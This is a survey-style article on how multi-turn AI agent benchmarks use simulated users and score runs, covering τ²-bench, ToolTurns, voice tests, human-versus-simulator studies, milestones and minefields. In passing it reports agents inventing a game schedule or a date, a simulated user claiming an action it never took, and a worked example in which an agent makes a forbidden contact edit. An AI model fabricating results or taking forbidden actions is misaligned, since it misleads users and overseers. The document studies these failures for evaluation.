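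Success fell as tasks required more actions. In the default setup, with a simulated user, both models scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven. They did better without a user, but the gap shrank from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. Barres and Dong conclude that communication isn't the only thing that makes long tasks hard. That seems right, since the agents also struggled when they worked alone. Once the default score is near zero, it can't fall much further, so the gap has to narrow as the score without a user drops. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that communication matters less on long tasks.

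Task length also varies with the type of problem. Repairs to basic phone service took 2.3 actions on average, while repairs to picture messaging took 6, and every task with eight or nine faults was about picture messaging. Picture messaging works only if service and mobile data do, so the agent has to check those first. Some of the decline may reflect these dependencies rather than the number of steps.

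Barres and Dong also gave the users different personas. The "easy" one is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable using a phone and reports back in detail. The "hard" one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who doesn't know what a VPN is, volunteers no information, and worries that a reboot will delete photos of the grandchildren. Agents tended to do better with the easy persona than with the hard one, but on a third group of tasks, where the user had no persona, they did no better than with the hard one and sometimes did worse.

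That last result is difficult to interpret. Each task had one randomly assigned persona, so the agents faced the easy and hard users on different tasks, with only a few dozen tasks per group. Chance differences between the tasks could explain some of the pattern. Running every task with every persona would have given a cleaner comparison.

### Follow-up requests across thousands of tools

τ²-bench has three domains and a few dozen tools. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, a benchmark from November 2026, gave up changeable business records in order to test conversations over a much wider range of tools. It has 2,620 problems, which draw on 1,827 web services from the ToolBench collection. Each begins with a deliberately vague request. In one, the user asks only when an upcoming "big game" will take place. The simulated user holds back two to four details, in this case the NBA,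 Los Angeles, the Lakers and October, and reveals them if the agent asks.

After the agent answers, the simulated user makes a follow-up request based on the conversation so far, and later a second one. With three requests per problem, each agent receives 7,860 scores. Most tool results come from stored responses, and a language model makes up the missing ones. An LLM judge decides whether the agent fully met each request, because there is no final database to compare.

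Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine agents, succeeded on 69.6% of requests but completed all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. If the three outcomes were independent, it would have completed all three in about 34% of conversations (0.696³). The higher actual rate means that successes cluster in the same conversations, either because some problems are easier or because a good start helps later.

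The game question led to a different conversation with each agent. Gemma 4 asked which sport the user meant, learned that it was the Lakers in October, and found dates that its tool results supported. GPT-4o-mini didn't ask, picked an unrelated playoff game from a news search and reported its date. GPT-OSS asked the right question but invented a schedule. The simulated user had no way of knowing this, so both of its follow-ups were about a game with an invented date. A fixed list of questions would not have included those follow-ups. But because different agents get different follow-ups, their later scores are harder to compare.

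All nine agents scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request. From the first request to the last, Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% and GPT-OSS from 65.2% to 49.0%. Some of the decline may come from the scoring rather than from agents losing track as a conversation goes on, because the judge receives only the tool results from the current request. In one conversation, Gemma 4 repeated a wallet balance that it had correctly looked up for the previous request, and the judge marked the balance as fabricated. (The answer may still have been wrong, because a newer lookup had returned an empty list.) Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the decline comes from the judge's missing context. Part of GPT-OSS's decline also came from answering in an ordinary message without calling the tool that closes a request, which it did in 56.1% of its conversations. The simulated user then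 kept talking, and the judge scored whatever came last.

### Users who speak and interrupt

In all these benchmarks, the user types and the agent has unlimited time to read the message. Ray and colleagues turned 278 τ²-bench tasks into simulated phone calls. A language model writes the caller's lines, including "um" and "uh", and a speech program reads them aloud in one of several voices. The testers' software then adds background noise and phone-line sound quality. It passes audio between the caller and the agent in 200-millisecond slices, so both can speak at once. Every two seconds while the agent is talking, one language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should murmur "mm-hmm". The caller may also cough or say "hold on" to someone else in the room.

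The voice tasks and their scoring by final records are almost the same as in text, so the results can be compared. GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in text. Three voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between late 2025 and early 2026, solved 31% to 51% with clean audio and American accents, and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions.

Much of the gap between text and clean speech may come from differences in reasoning rather than from speech itself. GPT-5 reasons at length before it acts. GPT-4.1 doesn't, and it solved only 54% of the tasks in text, barely more than the best voice system. Later results support this explanation. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its article *𝜏-voice* that the best voice score had reached 67% by April 2026, and that the largest jump, of 29 points, came with a voice model that reasons.

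The drop from clean to realistic audio is better evidence about spoken users, because the agent stays the same. Ray and colleagues added each difficulty separately in the retail domain, with these success rates:

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
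| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points and Google's by only one. Interruptions and other turn-taking behavior lowered OpenAI's score by 14 points, and they hurt both OpenAI's and Google's scores more than noise or accents did. Differences of a few points over 114 tasks could be due to chance, including xAI's apparent improvement when callers interrupted. The accents came from synthetic voices, so real speakers might give different results.

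The most common obstacle was identifying the caller. In text, a customer types an email address and the agent copies it into a tool call. By phone, agents misheard names and addresses even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and an agent must find the account before it can do anything else. The agents also had to judge which sounds needed a response. OpenAI's system responded to all of the callers' turns but ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and asides that needed no response. Google's ignored 54% of them but was far less responsive when callers did need an answer.

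A simulated user who speaks can also change a request while the agent is still working on it. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the τ-Voice simulator to do this at chosen moments. The user makes five requests, whose tools take between 5 and 60 seconds, and then adds a sixth, withdraws one or asks to hear one result first. When requests changed in this way, the best of five commercial voice agents delivered all the required results in only 55% of cases. In other tests, the user interrupted the agent's spoken report with a question or a request to pause. Four of the five agents then left out at least 23% of the information on average. Each condition had only 20 cases, so small differences between the agents mean little, but the omissions are large. The agents were recent and included GPT-Live-1, which He and colleagues cite as completing 84.7% of tasks on an English voice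 benchmark that didn't test such changes systematically.

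## How far simulated users resemble real ones

A score from conversations with a simulated user is most informative when the model playing the user follows its instructions, behaves roughly as a person would, and leads to about the same agent scores and rankings as real users would. A simulated user can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a simulated customer may follow its instructions perfectly but be more patient than any real customer, and a test with such customers might still rank the better of two agents first.

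### Whether simulated users follow their instructions

Barres and Dong had two annotators review each of 200 τ²-bench conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The annotators looked for messages that broke the general guidelines or the task's instructions, misused a tool, or didn't fit the conversation. They counted an error as critical if it kept the agent from completing the task, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted her goal.

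| Domain | Conversations | With any user error | With a critical user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

At these rates, an agent that made no mistakes would still have failed about one in eight airline and retail conversations.

Barres and Dong attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the user's tools. A model that can check the simulated phone has less need to invent an answer, and the tools also limit which actions the user can take. This explanation is plausible, but the domains differ in other ways. A telecom user mostly wants a working phone, while a retail customer may have several conditions and fallback requests to keep track of. The critical error rates also come from small samples, six conversations for retail and three for telecom.

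Tools help only if the simulated user calls them. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had seven models play the user in 375 tasks from the τ²-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. A language model then graded each user against criteria taken from its own instructions, usually four to eight per task. All seven models did worst in telecom, where they met every criterion in only 25% to 78% of runs, depending on the model. In one run, a Gemma model said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 annotations, because the models and graders were different, but they suggest that tools alone don't ensure that a simulated user follows its instructions.

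The simulated users' most common violation was giving information too early. One opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his phone number, before the agent had asked for either. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, and in many comparisons the rate went up. Users who abandoned or changed their goal lowered the rate by about 52 points, but they were much rarer. The success rate is therefore a poor way to detect the most common violation. In successful runs where users disclosed too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions, so it passed without doing all the information gathering that the task was supposed to test. Users committed at least one violation in 24% of all successful runs.

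The grading missed some errors. Jain and Sandhu also checked the users' telecom tool calls against the required ones without using a language model, and found 54 runs in which the user had skipped a required action. The grader had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of those runs.

Benchmark developers have begun to measure and repair these faults. For *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same kind, the developers compared how often three candidate models made errors as the user, then chose GLM-5.2. They also checked that it made no fewer errors when the agent was also GLM-5.2. For ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues had the user model check its own messages and rewrite faulty ones before the agent saw them. In a test on 536 rewritten messages, detectable defects fell by 41%, and human annotators preferred the new version in 63% of sampled pairs. However, the rewriting made little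 difference to quality scores for whole conversations.

### Two studies that used people instead

A simulated customer can follow its instructions and still be unrealistic. In early 2026, two groups tested realism by having people play the customer in τ-bench. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) focused on differences between groups of people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a much larger set of simulators.

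| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
| Participants | About 40 in most of nine groups, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, all in the United States |
| Conversations | Four per participant | Three per task, with different people each time |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
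| Simulators compared with people | GPT-4o | 31 models |

In both studies, participants read the fictional customer's instructions and chatted with the agent, and the researchers scored the result with τ-bench's usual rule. Seshadri and colleagues first removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions, so that neither people nor models would act out a character.

### How simulated customers behave differently

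Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people were much terser and blunter than simulated customers. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for his name and ZIP code. The human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure!", gave the details in full sentences and apologized for not knowing the order number. Of the messages people sent, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, while people did so in 15% of theirs, and it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did.

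Human and simulated customers also reacted differently when something went wrong. When the agent looked at the wrong booking in an airline task, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. The GPT-4o customer apologized, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to go ahead with another change in the meantime. Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and cooperating through errors. The examples support this, but the measurements are weaker evidence of how customers react to errors, because the researchers counted words such as "instead" and "unacceptable" in all of a customer's messages, not only those that followed a mistake.

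To compare simulators, Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored each feature of their behavior by how close its frequency was to the human one:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Here M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The overall index averages such scores within four areas of behavior (style, sharing information, asking for clarification, and reacting to errors), then takes the mean of those four averages and two other components. These measure whether agents succeed as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the model rates conversations as people do. One batch of participants compared with another scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

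Stronger models were not reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Four models trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to be more realistic by revealing information gradually, varying its tone, pushing back and showing frustration, its overall score on a set of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but its messages expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people's.

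Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were about twice as polite as people and asked about twice as many questions. The number of turns and average message length were similar, so these basic statistics would not have revealed the differences.

### Whether agents succeed as often with people

To compare success rates, Seshadri and colleagues ran each τ-bench retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks from each of the six possible difficulty levels, from no successes in five runs to five out of five. Their main measure is a calibration error:

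error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

For each difficulty level i, hᵢ is the success rate with people, sᵢ is the success rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The error is zero if the two success rates are equal at every level.

The error was 15.1 percentage points with participants in the United States. The overall success rates were closer, at 45% with people and 50% in simulation, because errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. Simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed but the agent succeeded with people 31% of the time. It overestimated the agent on moderately difficult tasks, where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded but only 39% of runs with people did.

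The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to the design, because their simulated success rate is zero by definition and the simulation could only underestimate success with real users. Chance adds to the effect, since five runs are too few to separate tasks the agent can't do from tasks it only sometimes completes. The result for moderate tasks is more informative because the simulation could have overestimated or underestimated success, but it comes from only three tasks.

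Zhou, Sun and colleagues largely avoided this problem by defining difficulty as the average success rate across all the simulators. Their agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the most favorable one. It succeeded less often with the models trained to imitate people than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

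A simulator can also reproduce people's success rates without otherwise resembling them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as the error between different batches of people, but its overall index was the second lowest of the 27 general-purpose models. GPT-5.1 had the fourth-highest index of all 31 models, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. Developers who want accurate success rates therefore can't choose a simulator only by how human it sounds.

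Part of the difference in success rates may come from asking people to play a role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that simulation hides the ambiguity and misunderstandings of real conversations. That's probably partly true. But a paid participant can also overlook one of the fictional customer's requests, and a real customer is less likely to forget why she contacted the shop. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding conversations in which a language model judged the role-playing to be poor, although their participants were still pursuing someone else's goals. The agents'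 success rates with human participants are therefore useful for comparison, but may be lower than they would be with real customers.

Participants in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues considered the task a success in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures. A satisfied customer is therefore weak evidence of a correct result, though this doesn't show that the benchmark was usually wrong, since participants didn't know what the final records should have been. Simulated satisfaction is even weaker evidence, as GPT-5.1 rated the agent in the same conversations much more humanlike than participants did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

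### Differences between dialects and countries

In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. They also recruited English speakers aged 18 to 34 in three other countries.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
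| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest among older participants, although the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers included only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant.

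The cause of the dialect gap is unclear. The agent called the right tool with wrong details in 39% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25% for the other group. But the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences. Whatever the cause, a benchmark with a single simulated customer produces only one success rate, so it can't show that an agent serves some groups less well.

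Changing the simulator's prompt reduced its calibration error for some groups but increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the customer simulated by GPT-4o to limit its politeness, the error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the customer a typical name and city from each country reduced the error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6.

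### How much depends on the choice of simulator

Results also vary between simulators. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent for all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In Jain and Sandhu's test, GPT-5.5's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which of the seven models played the user. In retail alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each combination had only one run per task, so chance accounts for some of the spread.

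*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a still clearer case, with four runs per task. GLM-4.5-Air succeeded on 57.0% of τ²-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer and 80.7% when Sonnet 5 did. All four agents tested scored highest with Sonnet 5 in all three domains. The 23.7-point difference is larger than many of the differences between agents that benchmarks are supposed to measure, so scores from tests with different simulators aren't comparable. The higher scores aren't necessarily inflated, since a better simulator may make fewer of the critical errors that cause good agents to fail.

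Rankings changed less than scores. In telecom, the four agents kept the same order with all three simulators. In retail, the same agent always came first, although its lead shrank to 0.2 points with Sonnet 5.

The simulator can also affect conclusions about whether a method works. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026) tested ToolNet and H-EPM, two versions of a technique that records which tools followed one another in earlier successful runs and uses this record to guide the agent's next call. They also tested "insight memory", which gives the agent written advice drawn from past runs. Their main tests on ToolSandbox used GPT-4o as the simulated user, and they repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 for two agents. The table shows how much each method changed the agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asterisks mark statistically significant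 changes.

| Agent | Method | GPT-4o as user | GPT-4.1 as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ToolNet | +0.006 | +0.021 |
| Qwen3-8B | H-EPM | −0.024 | +0.034 |
| Qwen3-8B | Insight memory | +0.056* | +0.065* |
| Gemma 4 E4B | ToolNet | −0.041* | −0.002 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | H-EPM | −0.034 | −0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Insight memory | +0.032 | +0.009 |

H-EPM left the Qwen agent below its baseline when GPT-4o simulated the user and above it when GPT-4.1 did, although neither difference was significant. ToolNet significantly harmed the Gemma agent in the GPT-4o experiment but had almost no effect in the GPT-4.1 experiment, so testing only ToolNet with Gemma would have led to a different conclusion depending on the simulator. The paper's main conclusion held in both experiments. Neither version of tool graph memory significantly helped either agent, and insight memory scored highest in all four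 comparisons. The second experiment also used GPT-4.1 in the earlier runs from which the memories were built, so the changes in results don't come only from the different user in the final test.

### What simulation can support

Defenders of simulation first cite its low cost. Barres and Dong paid about six cents per conversation for GPT-4.1 to play the user, and about $40 in total to run every task in three domains once. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, or about $11 each. Simulators also make it practical to test each new agent with the same instructions and to run each task many times, which would be difficult with people.

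Dou and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that simulated users can also help compare assistants. They had 107 people work with nine assistants on math problems or documents and rate the assistants. GPT-4o then played similar users, guided by detailed profiles of how each person wrote and what they knew. Ratings from the simulated conversations had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.77 for math and 0.70 for documents, where 1 would mean the same order. Without the profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle emotional conversations, reports similar agreement with human rankings, 0.82 with one simulator and 0.70 with another. But neither study tests agents that change records under a policy. In each of the two τ-bench studies, people talked to only one agent, so those studies can't show whether people and simulators would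 rank customer-service agents in the same order.

A simulator can also distort a ranking without looking unrealistic. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, then tried to detect them with four existing sets of quality measures. Each set detected at most six of the faults, and all four missed users told to excuse one agent's mistakes, even though this changed the agents' ranks. In a separate comparison of six simulators on 351 real work sessions, the simulator whose ranking of agents best matched a reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like the original users.

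Simulation without human participants can support claims about what an agent does in a particular situation. If a simulated customer clearly asks for a refund to her card and the agent sends it to someone else's card, the agent has made a real error, even if she behaves unusually. Simulation can also show that one agent outperforms another with a given simulator. That conclusion is more convincing if the difference is large and persists with simulators built on models from several families.

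Simulation alone cannot show what share of real customers an agent would serve correctly, whether it works equally well for different groups, or how it handles the terse, annoyed or mistaken people that simulators rarely imitate well. Agreement between simulators doesn't answer these questions either, because many simulators behave in similar ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

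## Scoring the steps of a single run

A score based only on the final records leaves out how the agent reached them, so step scoring uses the rest of the trajectory. Testers can compare the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, give credit for required events, penalize forbidden ones, measure wasted effort, or check how far the agent got before it made an invalid call. These methods can give the same run very different scores.

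### A run with a detour and a forbidden edit

Suppose a user asks a phone assistant to text Dana "Running late tonight". Cellular service is off, but the user doesn't mention this. The user shares an address book with relatives, and every edit reaches their phones at once, so the task forbids changing any contact. The agent makes seven calls:

| Call | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
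| 1 | Looks up Dana in the contacts | 555-0142 |
| 2 | Sends the message to 555-0142 | Error: no cellular service |
| 3 | Checks the wifi | Wifi is on |
| 4 | Changes Dana's number to +1 555-0142 | Contact changed |
| 5 | Turns on cellular service | Service is on |
| 6 | Changes Dana's number back | Contact changed |
| 7 | Sends the message to 555-0142 | Message sent |

It then tells the user that Dana has the message. The shortest route would have been three calls: look up Dana, turn on cellular service and send the message.

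### Matching a reference sequence

Testers can write down the three calls of the shortest route and measure how much the agent's calls overlap with them. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

All three reference calls appear among the agent's seven calls, so precision is 3/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.60. A stricter version that requires exactly the reference calls, in the reference order, would fail the run.

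*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of matching on simulated conversations in 25 domains, such as flights, hotels and combinations of the two. A conversation passes only if the agent made every reference call with the right parameters and got the same results. Extra calls don't affect the pass rate, but they lower precision and therefore F1.

Of the 12 models, a different one came first on each measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for choosing tools, at 93.3%, but passed only 50.7% of tasks at least once in three runs. Gemma 4 31B had a slightly lower F1, 92.6%, but passed 61.3% of tasks. Gemma made a few more of the required calls, while Opus made fewer unnecessary ones.

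Long tasks are hard to pass under the pass rule because one missing call fails the whole conversation. If an agent had a 95% chance of making each required call, independently of the others, it would make all 20 calls of a long task only 36% of the time. No model passed any scenario that combined eight or eleven domains.

A fixed reference can also hide an agent's recovery from a mistake. In Noorain and colleagues' arithmetic chains, none of the 580 wrong steps was followed by a correct one, but an agent that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have scored the same, because it couldn't have returned to the reference values. A statistical model fitted to the data gave confident estimates of how much early errors hurt, even though the scoring rule predetermined the result.

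### Settings that block other tools in ToolSandbox

Dana's task resembles those in ToolSandbox, the phone-assistant benchmark that Lu and colleagues built at Apple. The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for contacts, messages, reminders, maps and similar functions. GPT-4o plays the user. Telling it what it should and shouldn't know and showing it sample conversations cut the share of runs in which it invented facts from 12.4% to 7.0%, and the share in which it failed to follow instructions from 6.2% to 0.8%.

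ToolSandbox tests implicit state dependencies, where one tool works only if another has put the phone in the right state. Sending a message requires cellular service, searching for stocks requires wifi, and finding the phone's position requires location service. The agent can't turn on any of these while the phone is in low battery mode, so one dependency can depend on another. For example, a user may ask the agent to send a message without mentioning settings. The agent may try to send it, learn that cellular service is off, try to turn it on, and learn that it first has to turn off low battery mode. It then has to turn on cellular service and try the message again.

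In the 2024 tests, some larger models did worse on these dependencies than smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 69.2 out of 100, compared with 82.6 for GPT-3.5, and Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5, compared with 84.5 for the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models often issued dependent calls at the same time, such as turning on cellular service and sending a message. ToolSandbox always treats such calls as if they ran in the wrong order, so the message fails. A real phone might sometimes have sent it, but an agent that relies on this would fail unpredictably.

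### How milestones give partial credit

A milestone is an event that must occur during the run. Dana's task could have three:

- **A:** Cellular service changes to on.
- **B:** The agent searches the contacts for Dana.
- **C:** The agent calls the messaging tool with Dana's number and the right text, after A and B.

A and B can happen in either order, but both must come before C. These requirements form a partial order, because they fix the order of some events but not others. In Lu and colleagues' version of this task, a fourth milestone checks that the message is in the phone's database.

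To score a run, the testers' program saves a snapshot after every turn and rates how well each snapshot matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then looks for the best overall alignment, meaning an assignment of milestones to snapshots that respects the required order:

score₊ = max over f of (1/m) Σ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ))

Here m is the number of milestones, vᵢ is a milestone, f(vᵢ) is the snapshot assigned to it, and sim is how well the two match.

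In the run above, milestone C could match call 2 or call 7, because the agent sent the same message to the same number both times. If the program matched C to call 2, milestone A would have to come earlier, when cellular service was still off. A would then score 0, and the average would be 2/3. If the program matches C to call 7, it can match B to call 1 and A to call 5, so all three milestones score 1 and the run gets full marks for milestones. The failed attempt, the wifi check and the edits to the contact don't lower this score, because milestones don't measure efficiency.

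A single milestone can also earn partial credit. To check a message in the database, the program may require an exact phone number but accept similar wording. It then takes the geometric mean of the two scores. If the wording scores 0.8, the milestone scores √(1 × 0.8), or about 0.89, when the number is right, and 0 when the number is wrong, regardless of the wording.

Partial credit helps testers see where a run failed, whereas a score based on the final state would record only that it failed. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o ran out of turns before finishing the task. Its milestones show that it had fixed the phone's settings and found the current location, but had used most of its turns doing so.

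### Why touching a minefield gives zero

A minefield is an event that must not occur. The program aligns minefields with the run in the same way as milestones, then calculates the final score:

score = score₊ if score₋ = 0, and 0 otherwise

Here score₋ is how well the run matches the minefields. Any match above zero cancels all the credit from milestones.

Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly in scenarios where they have removed a tool the agent needs. For example, the agent may have a tool for calculating the time between two dates but no way to find today's date. It could then call the tool only with an invented date, so any call to it is a minefield. GPT-4 made up the date and called the tool, so it scored zero.

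If hitting a minefield removed only a fraction of the score, an agent could make up for an invented date by completing other milestones. The zero rule prevents this. It suits events that are never acceptable, but it gives trivial and disastrous violations the same score. It also covers only events that the test writers anticipated. An LLM judge that checks the run against written rules can catch others, though it makes mistakes too.

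In Dana's task, any change to the contacts would count as a minefield. The table shows how the methods score the original run and a six-call version in which the agent never changes the number back.

| Method | Contact restored | Contact left changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 1 |
| End state | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap with the reference calls (F1) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Milestones alone | 1 | 1 |
| Milestones and minefield | 0 | 0 |

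End-state scoring catches the forbidden edit only if the contact is still changed when the run ends, although the relatives' phones received the edit either way. The overlap score is higher when the agent leaves the contact changed, because restoring it takes an extra call that isn't in the reference. Only the minefield catches the edit whether or not the agent restores the contact.

Minefields can also give high scores to agents that do very little. In the 2024 scenarios with a missing tool, Mistral 7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although Mistral averaged 29.8 across all scenarios and GPT-4o averaged 73.0. Lu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high score to its trouble recognizing when to call a tool, which kept it from making forbidden calls. In runs from 2026, however, Hwang and colleagues found that agents called irrelevant tools in these scenarios and still got credit because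 nobody had marked those calls as minefields.

Newer models don't necessarily score much higher on ToolSandbox. When Hwang and colleagues tested models on a subset of 207 scenarios, GPT-4.1 averaged 72.4 and GPT-5.1 averaged 70.1. The subset and set-up differ from those used in 2024, so these scores don't show that agents have stopped improving. Errors by the simulated user or overly narrow milestones may also lower the scores.

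Hwang and colleagues also converted the graded scores to pass or fail, with any run above 0.55 counted as a pass. An agent that reaches three of four milestones can therefore pass even if it misses the one that matters most to the user. This makes the average more useful for locating problems than for deciding whether an agent completed the task.

### How far a run gets before an invalid call

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, score a run by checking whether its prefixes are executable. A prefix is the first k calls of a run. It is executable if every call in it uses an available tool, has valid arguments, refers to values that exist, and meets the tool's preconditions at that point. A program checks this by replaying the calls, without an LLM judge, a list of required events, or a reference sequence.

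For a run of T calls, the first-error depth (FED) is the position of the first invalid call, or T + 1 if there is none. Rezaeian and colleagues derive four other measures from it:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Prefix executability curve at k | Share of all runs that reach call k with no invalid call so far |
| Trajectory executability rate | Share of runs with no invalid call at all |
| Normalized area | Average of (FED − 1) / T |
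| Recovery rate | Share of runs with an invalid call that still succeed |

In Dana's task, the first invalid call is call 2, so the run's normalized area is (2 − 1)/7, or 0.14. The run counts as a recovery because the agent eventually sent the message.

Rezaeian and colleagues tested three models on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, 200 ToolSandbox scenarios, and all 164 standard airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench, the 2026 successor to τ²-bench. They compared four agent designs, running each model and design once per task. The first design alternated between reasoning and calling tools. The second wrote a plan and followed it without any check. The third had a language model check the plan for invalid steps before the agent started. The fourth wrote a plan but didn't have to follow it. The table gives the results for the first three designs with GPT-5.4.

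| Benchmark | Agent design | Runs with no invalid call | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | No plan | 69% | 61% |
| Berkeley | Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% |
| Berkeley | Checked plan | 94% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | No plan | 74% | 59% |
| ToolSandbox | Unchecked plan | 48% | 69% |
| ToolSandbox | Checked plan | 94% | 63% |
| τ³-bench | No plan | 95% | 43% |
| τ³-bench | Unchecked plan | 93% | 51% |
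| τ³-bench | Checked plan | 93% | 46% |

On the Berkeley tasks, both plan-following agents succeeded 94% of the time, but the one with unchecked plans made an invalid call in more than half of its runs. The contrast was even greater with Llama 4 Maverick. With unchecked plans, it succeeded in 148 of 200 runs but made an invalid call in 138 of those successes, which its success rate alone doesn't show.

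The recovery rate is harder to interpret. With GPT-5.4 on the Berkeley tasks, the agent with no plan recovered in none of its 61 runs with an invalid call, while the agent with unchecked plans recovered in 88% of its 106 such runs. The same model made the calls in both cases, so the difference probably doesn't come only from skill at recovering. The unchecked plans may have led to less harmful invalid calls.

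On τ³-bench, invalid calls explain few of the failures. Without a plan, GPT-5.4 made only valid calls in 155 of 164 runs, but more than half of those runs still failed. The tools enforce only part of the policy, so an agent can fail without making a call they would reject.

Checking plans in advance also brought no clear benefit on τ³-bench. In a separate comparison that started from the same plans, the most thorough check raised the share of runs with no invalid call by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. That check added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans go out of date as the simulated user reveals more information, but they didn't test this.

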